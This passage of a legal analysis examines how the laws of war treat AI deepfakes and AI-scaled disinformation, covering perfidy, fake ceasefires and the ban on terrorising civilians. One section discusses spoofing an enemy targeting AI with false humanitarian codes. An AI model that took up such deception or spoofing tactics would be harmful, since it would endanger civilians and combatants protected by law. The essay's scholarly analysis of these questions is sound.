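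*FM 27-10* also gives a practical reason for tolerating bogus orders: a party may generally use deceptions that the enemy ought to guard against. Armies have always had to check that their orders are genuine, using passwords, codes or a second call. A good deepfake makes checking more necessary, but the enemy's failure to check does not make the deception unlawful.

### A surrender that never happened

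Law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crockett, then a law student, describe a clearer violation in *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2020). A commander of the fictional Blue Republic, whose troops are close to giving up a city, receives a deepfake of his own chief of defence staff. In it, the chief says that the enemy, Redland, has surrendered and that its soldiers will arrive within the hour, and orders the defenders to stand down. The commander's communications specialist tries to confirm the message by other means but cannot get through. Redland's forces enter the city unopposed and then attack.

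This video, like the Zelensky fake, shows the target's own leader. But here the Blue soldiers hold their fire because they think the law obliges them to spare people who are surrendering, and Redland exploits their obedience to kill them. All the elements of perfidy are present, so whether a deepfake is perfidious does not depend on whom it impersonates.

A fake offer to surrender can be perfidy without a video, and even if the attack comes days later. In an example from the 2013 Tallinn Manual, a unit emails the enemy an offer to surrender at a given place some days later, then ambushes the troops who come. Price (2020), an article on perfidy in cyberspace, points out that the soldiers killed need not have known about the email, as long as it deceived someone with the authority to send them.

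The dispute about whether perfidy includes capture could matter here. If Redland had used the video to surround the defenders and capture them all without firing a shot, it would have breached Article 37(1) if the Protocol bound it. The same operation would not be perfidy under the American view of customary law. Yet in 1956 the US Army considered it improper to feign surrender to gain any advantage over the enemy.

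### A ceasefire that nobody agreed to

False announcements of a ceasefire are the hardest case. *FM 27-10*, an Army manual, states that it "would be treacherous" to broadcast to the enemy that the two sides had agreed on an armistice when they had not. But the manual also lists false radio messages and psychological warfare as legitimate ruses, so the Army did not object to all lies told by radio.

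The manual applied a broader standard than the one states adopted two decades later in Article 37(1). Under the manual, a lie is improper if it breaks faith with the enemy or if there is "a moral obligation to speak the truth". *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army training text, notes this difference and uses the armistice broadcast to illustrate it. The manual objects to treachery because it destroys the basis for restoring peace without one side annihilating the other. Soldiers who cannot trust the announcement of an armistice have little reason to stop shooting when a real one begins.

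If a party fakes a ceasefire announcement so that it can shell enemy troops as they leave their trenches, the better view is that it commits perfidy. Under Article 37(1), this depends on whether a ceasefire is a protection that IHL gives. The law of war has long contained rules on armistices, and a soldier who hears that one is in force will believe that the enemy may not lawfully fire on him. One could argue that a ceasefire is not such a protection, because soldiers keep their weapons and combatant status during it, and only an agreement between the parties restrains the enemy.

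If a government uses a fake only to gain time for a retreat, nobody dies and there is no perfidy. But as Price explains, the ban on misusing a flag of truce is absolute and applies even if nobody is hurt. An officer who raises a white flag merely to delay the enemy therefore breaks the law, while a government that fakes a ceasefire announcement for the same purpose may not. A deepfake of an officer carrying a white flag might fall under the ban, since even the stricter reading in the 2013 Tallinn Manual covers cyber operations that display a protective sign. It is hard to see why the legality of the lie should depend on whether it shows a white flag.

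### Where the lawyers disagree

Jensen and Crockett expect few uses of deepfakes to be unlawful in themselves, and they treat fake messages that move troops or supplies as ruses. Nasu agrees in his article for the Lieber Institute. He would call a deepfake perfidious only if it created an expectation of protection under the law of armed conflict and someone suffered the required harm.

*Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (Akkuş 2025), an article in the journal *Laws*, is stricter and treats fake surrender and truce announcements as violations of IHL. All of these writers would condemn the Redland ambush, but they disagree about fakes that deceive soldiers without involving a legal protection or without leading to any harm.

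Akkuş argues that a deepfake of an enemy commander ordering "surrender or withdrawal" is clearly perfidy, because it invokes the protection owed to people who are out of the fight. This is wrong about withdrawal, because a retreating army has not surrendered and may lawfully be attacked. On surrender, Akkuş leaves out the intent to betray, which perfidy requires. If the makers of the Zelensky video lacked that intent, the video was a ruse, like a small force's claim to have surrounded a large one.

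The article is also inconsistent about forged orders. Akkuş suggests in one passage that an order sending troops to a vulnerable position meets the criteria for perfidy if they are then killed or captured, but concludes in another that a fake order to retreat, spread on social media, would be lawful. The second answer is correct, because perfidy requires a deception that invokes a legal protection, and a fake order does not invoke one even if it leads to deaths. His view on truces is stronger, since the text of Article 37(1) leaves room for it and the Army's old doctrine supports it.

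Akkuş thinks the line between perfidy and ruses is too vague to apply except in the clearest cases, and he proposes amending Article 37(1). The amendment would list as perfidy any deliberately deceptive digital communication meant to give the enemy, its government or its population false beliefs about the sender's military intentions. That would ban much of the deception that armies now use lawfully. An army could still set out dummy tanks to suggest an attack that will never come, but it could not post a fake photograph of tanks for the same purpose. The amendment would also fit the Zelensky video badly, because the video misled people about Ukraine's intentions and not about those of Russia, the sender. Akkuş calls his proposals aspirational.

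### Misled civilians and failed tricks

The ban on perfidy covers only acts that deceive an adversary, so it does little to protect civilians. In another part of the CCDCOE exercise, a state hacks a Red Cross phone app and announces that aid will be handed out beside a bridge. Thousands of civilians come, and the crowd stops the enemy from sending reinforcements to soldiers under deadly attack. The hackers intended the soldiers' deaths and the trick caused them, but it is not perfidy because the people who trusted the message were civilians. The state probably still broke the law by misusing the name of the Red Cross, but that rule would not have applied if it had impersonated the local council.

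In Jensen and Crockett's story, civilians who hear of the false surrender leave their shelters to celebrate and are caught in the fighting. Jensen and Crockett discuss this harm under the duty of constant care. They also consider fakes meant to cause panic, which fall under a separate ban on terrorising civilians.

A failed attempt may also fall outside the prohibition of perfidy. If the Blue commander had suspected the video and kept his soldiers at their posts, Redland might have broken no rule on perfidy. In Schmitt's 2013 manual, the experts were split on this. Some followed the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which describes it as evident that the prohibition also covers failed attempts. Others thought the wording of the treaties requires someone to have been killed or hurt.

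Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, argues in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) that attempted perfidy should be unlawful even when it fails. He is mainly concerned with fighters who disguise themselves as civilians, and says a rule that depends on results does too little to deter them. The argument applies well to deepfakes. Soldiers who see a hundred fake surrenders learn to distrust the next white flag even if none of the fakes fooled them, and AI makes it easy to produce that many. But Corn's reform would not have made the Zelensky video unlawful, because an attempt at perfidy must still be an attempt to betray trust in a legal protection.

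### Deceiving a machine

All these cases assume that a person is deceived. The 2013 manual's experts also disagreed about malware that stops an enemy commander's heart by getting his pacemaker to accept it as a message from a medical provider. The majority thought that betraying the confidence of a computer system was enough for perfidy. Price sides with the minority. He argues that Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and computers do not believe things. He adds that the Rome Statute's definition of the crime refers to the confidence of "one or more persons".

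Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei argue in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) that an AI system can rely on a false signal in the sense that matters for perfidy. In their example, a convoy of unmanned vehicles transmits humanitarian codes, an enemy AI system classifies it as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then releases drones that kill the defenders. They argue that the system relied on the signal because it acted as the law requires. If this did not count as reliance, an army that programmed its weapons to respect ambulances would be easier to attack this way than one that did not, and would have a reason to remove the restraint.

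Price's reading is closer to the text, but the convoy differs from the pacemaker in a way that supports White and his colleagues. Unlike a pacemaker, the targeting system is used to apply the law of war. Commanders set it up to spare whatever carries medical signals, and in doing so they placed their own trust in those signals in advance. One can therefore call the convoy perfidious without supposing that a machine believes anything. Existing law would also prohibit part of this conduct, since the ban on misusing protective signs extends to recognised electronic signals. It would help less if the attacker sent a signal that looks like random noise to a person but that the enemy's system has learned to associate with an ambulance.

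## Does the ban on terrorising civilians cover AI-scaled disinformation?

The ban on terrorising civilians covers AI-generated disinformation when the message threatens violence and the sender's main purpose is to terrify people. A false report that causes panic without threatening anyone probably falls outside the ban, however many people receive it. The hardest cases, such as a false air-raid alarm, fall between these two.

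Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits "acts or threats of violence" whose primary purpose is to spread terror among the civilian population. Article 13(2) of Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars, contains the same sentence. The ban is also customary law, so it binds states that have joined neither treaty. In its appeal judgment against Stanislav Galić, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia (ICTY 2006) held that the ban was already customary law when states wrote it into the Protocols. The tribunal's evidence included a 1987 statement by a State Department lawyer supporting the principle, although the United States had not joined Additional Protocol I.

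The ban covers acts or threats of violence that are aimed at civilians and whose primary purpose is to spread terror. It matters for disinformation because a party can make a threat with words alone.

### How judges proved the purpose in Sarajevo

Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, according to the ICTY's summary of the judgment. His soldiers shelled the city and sniped at its residents, and the trial judges convicted him in 2003.

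The first two conditions were fairly easy to establish. Sniping and shelling are plainly acts of violence, and most of the trial judges were convinced that the corps had fired on civilians directly or indiscriminately, killing hundreds and injuring thousands. Purpose was harder to establish, because an army that shells a city can usually name some military reason. The judges inferred it from what the victims were doing when the soldiers fired at them, and from the manner, timing and duration of the attacks. The attacks were numerous, but not consistently intense enough to suggest that the corps was trying to wipe out the population, and they had no discernible military significance. The judges concluded that the corps wanted Sarajevo's civilians to feel unsafe everywhere and at all hours. The appeals judges accepted this reasoning and added that the ban applies even if a party has other aims,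 as long as spreading terror is the principal one.

Galić also objected that nobody had proved the population was actually terrorised, but the appeals judges replied that the rule does not require such proof. When states drafted Additional Protocol I, twelve delegations wanted to ban acts "that spread terror", whatever their purpose. The French delegate pointed out that attacks in war always frighten civilians, so the law should prohibit the intention to spread terror, and the conference did not accept the change. Threats can therefore break the rule even if nobody believes them, but a lie that terrifies a whole city does not break it if the sender's main purpose was something else.

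A war crime requires more than a breach of the rule. *Crime of terror*, a case-law digest from the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work, quotes the 2009 appeal judgment against Dragomir Milošević, Galić's successor. The judges held that the tribunal could punish terror only if the victims had suffered grave consequences. Death or serious injury was not required, and the psychological impact on Sarajevo's residents was enough. The judges also said evidence of actual fear could help prove the intent to cause it.

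Both men's cases involved shelling and shooting. The trial judges in Galić's case expressly left open whether threats alone would be enough for a conviction, so these judgments give the least guidance on threats, the part of the rule that matters most for disinformation.

### Is a false siren a threat of violence?

Schmitt's 2013 manual confines its rule against terrorising civilians (Rule 36, renumbered Rule 98 in *Tallinn Manual 2.0*) to cyber attacks and threats of them. The 2013 commentary says that a threat to contaminate a city's drinking water by hacking its distribution system breaks the rule if the threat's primary purpose is terror. A false tweet that a deadly disease is spreading fast does not break it, even if the sender wants to cause panic, because the tweet is neither an attack nor a threat of one. The experts add that the law also forbids using cyber means to threaten an ordinary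 bombing for the purpose of terror.

Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha think the ban extends further. They write that hacking communication networks to spread false air-raid alarms could be unlawful if the hackers intend to keep residents in terror or to displace them. They do not explain how a false alarm amounts to a threat of violence. Ordinarily, a person who makes a threat says what they will do to the people they are threatening. A false alarm appears to come from the residents' own government, and the hackers don't say they will do anything.

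A siren is probably a threat when the enemy sounds it. It tells residents that the enemy is about to bomb them, so the enemy is announcing its own violence while hiding who is speaking. An anonymous note promising to kill someone tonight is still a threat. The epidemic tweet is different, because a virus is not violence by anybody. The argument is also weaker if the message concerns someone else's violence, such as an invented massacre by a local militia.

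The Galić appeal judgment slightly supports a broad reading. The judges said the nature of the acts or threats can vary, and noted in a footnote that during the drafting many states had mentioned "propaganda" as a possible method of terror. But the text they adopted requires violence or a threat of it.

Even if a siren is a threat, its sender may have a purpose other than terror. An army that sounds false alarms to stop the night shift at a munitions factory has a military aim, and any terror is incidental. Katz, in *Information Operations in International Humanitarian and Criminal Law*, observes that information operations commonly aim to confuse people, lower their morale or punish opponents, so terror may not be the primary purpose. But by the reasoning about Sarajevo, if the alarms sounded at irregular hours every night for a month in districts with no factories, it would be hard to think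 of a purpose other than terror.

Displacement, which the ICRC lawyers mention, fits the rule less well, because a party can empty a city with a calm, plausible lie, and the terror rule does not cover that. The lawyers cite a commander whom the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted after he spread fear in a city to "rid it" of its population. His conviction suggests that wanting to empty a city does not excuse terrorising its residents.

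A minority of the 2013 manual's experts went much further and concluded that customary law forbids any operation intended to terrorise civilians, even if terror is not its primary purpose. They combined Article 51(2) and state practice with Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which bans "measures of intimidation or of terrorism" and does not require an attack, but protects only civilians in enemy hands, mainly in occupied territory. On the minority's view, the epidemic tweet would be unlawful if its sender meant to terrify the population.

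### What AI has changed

One of the few direct measurements of how much AI increases propaganda output comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word from other outlets. It then began rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. The researchers could date the change partly because the site accidentally published the model's comments about its instructions. After the change, daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. Other changes inside the operation may have contributed to these increases.

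The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. The operation therefore used AI to publish more articles without measurably reducing their persuasiveness, even with a model far weaker than today's. But the study measured the opinions of Americans far from the fighting, not harm to civilians in a war.

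Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign aimed mainly at Ukraine, grew in a similar way. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that researchers counted 230 items between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, most of them made with AI tools. That is more than three times as many per month.

AI-made war videos reach very large audiences. BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* found that the three most viewed fake videos of the June 2025 conflict had over 100 million views between them. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, BBC Verify found AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images with hundreds of millions of views in total. Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* describes a video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper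 in flames that was viewed tens of millions of times. But view counts do not show whether viewers believed the videos, lived near the fighting or were harmed.

Many of these videos also do not come from a party to the conflict. In *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, Ward (2026) attributes the false material partly to state narratives and partly to individuals who want clicks and revenue. Tuquero, a reporter for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes accounts that post AI-generated imagery and draw up to millions of views but have no affiliation with the Iranian government. The terror rule does not apply to a private individual abroad who fakes a video for advertising money, even if it shows a burning skyscraper.

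Armies also make fakes. Bern's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes AI-generated videos in which Russian sources claim control of areas Russia has not seized. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, attributes such videos to Russian military units. IHL binds those units, but a false claim to have captured a town is not in itself a threat of violence, even if it frightens residents into leaving.

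Fakes can also cause harm unrelated to panic. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side cast permanent doubt on documented events. Survivors of an atrocity may suffer badly when strangers dismiss the evidence as fake, but the terror rule does not address that harm.

### Forty thousand calls in one night

Suppose an army besieging a city uses AI to make forty thousand phone calls in one night, telling residents in cloned voices to flee. The army is a party to the conflict and the calls are aimed at civilians, so whether the ban on terrorising civilians applies depends on the calls' content and purpose.

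In one version, the voice of the besieging general tells each family that his guns will destroy their street at dawn with everyone in it. This is a threat of violence, and if the army makes the calls mainly to terrify people, it breaks Article 51(2). The rule covers such threats whether or not they are sincere, so it does not matter that the general never recorded the message or that the guns never fire. But if the army is really about to shell an ammunition depot and tells the people next door to leave, the call is a warning, because its purpose is to save their lives even though it will also frighten them.

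If the mayor's cloned voice instead orders everyone to board buses because a gas main has failed, nobody is threatening violence, so the terror rule does not apply, even if the army wants to cause panic. If the voice says that enemy bombardment is about to begin, the call raises the same dispute as a false siren.

Rules on displacement cover some fake evacuation orders. Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids forcible transfers of protected people from occupied territory, although whether a trick counts as force is debatable. In civil wars to which Additional Protocol II applies, Article 17 forbids parties to order civilians to move for reasons related to the conflict, unless the civilians' security or imperative military reasons require it. Neither rule clearly applies in a war between states to places the enemy has not yet occupied. The main restraint there is the duty of constant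 care, which would weigh heavily against a fake order if the roads out were under fire.

Finally, a call in a local doctor's cloned voice might report that a lethal epidemic has reached the neighbourhood. This is an audio version of the false tweet in the 2013 manual, and on the manual's reading Article 51(2) does not cover it. Article 33 might cover it if the city were occupied. The call could also break other rules through its effects. Katz notes that Russian disinformation about COVID-19 may have led Ukrainians to forgo medical care. A call designed to keep patients out of hospitals would be hard to reconcile with the duty to respect and protect medical services.

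Only the general's call clearly breaks the ban on terrorising civilians, which is odd because residents might flee in equal terror after hearing the mayor or the doctor.

### Warnings that nobody believes

Article 57(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If the attacker knows that forged evacuation calls have made residents distrustful, an effective warning probably requires a channel that residents can check, or several channels at once. An attacker that made the forgeries itself can hardly claim that circumstances prevented an effective warning, because it created them. It must also estimate civilian casualties from how many people have left, not from how many it told to leave. But Article 57(2)(c) does not forbid the forgeries made in the preceding weeks, because it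 regulates only the warning before an attack.

The defending side can also undermine a genuine warning by telling residents it is fake. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that, within days of the start of the 2026 war with Iran, people were wrongly flagging real images as false, so residents might well believe such a claim. If the defender lies to keep residents near a barracks so that their presence protects it, the defender probably breaks Article 51(7), which forbids directing the movement of civilians to shield military objectives. The terror rule would not cover this lie, because it reassures people.

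### Does volume change the legal answer?

On one view, if one false epidemic report is lawful, so are a million copies, because no provision sets a number above which a lawful statement becomes unlawful. This view is consistent with Zhou's point that the legal framework stays the same whatever the channel. Katz objects that today's information operations differ "both in degree and in kind" from the misinformation that the drafters of the Protocols imagined. This difference is a good argument for a new rule, but it does not show that one already exists.

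Volume creates no new prohibition, but it can matter under the terror rule, which concerns terror among the population. The 2013 manual's experts agreed that terrifying one person or a few is not enough, unless the violence against them is meant to terrorise a significant part of the population. A single threatening call meant to frighten one family therefore falls outside the rule, while forty thousand identical calls may fall within it. The legal difference lies in the sender's aim, but the number of calls is good evidence of it.

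The number of AI-generated calls is weaker evidence that terror was the primary purpose than the scale of the attacks was in Sarajevo. There, the judges could infer purpose from a long campaign that used up ammunition and soldiers' time for no discernible military gain. An AI system can place another ten thousand calls for very little money, so a large number may show only that nobody set a limit. The choice of recipients and hours is stronger evidence. An army that calls only residential districts, between two and four in the morning, for eleven nights, is behaving much more like Galić's corps.

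Scale also makes harm easier to foresee. A commander who sends a rumour to every phone in a city at once should expect a stampede, even if one who starts a single rumour might not. The duty of constant care requires the commander to take that risk into account. In criminal law, scale can be part of the offence, since crimes against humanity require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Katz explains that "attack" has a broader meaning there than in IHL and can include pressure on a population to act in a particular way.

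AI may also leave better evidence of purpose than artillery does. Some DC Weekly articles included notes from the model about the slant its operators wanted, such as a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO. If investigators found an army's instruction to make the callers sound as frightening as possible, they would have much less need to infer the purpose from the pattern of calls.
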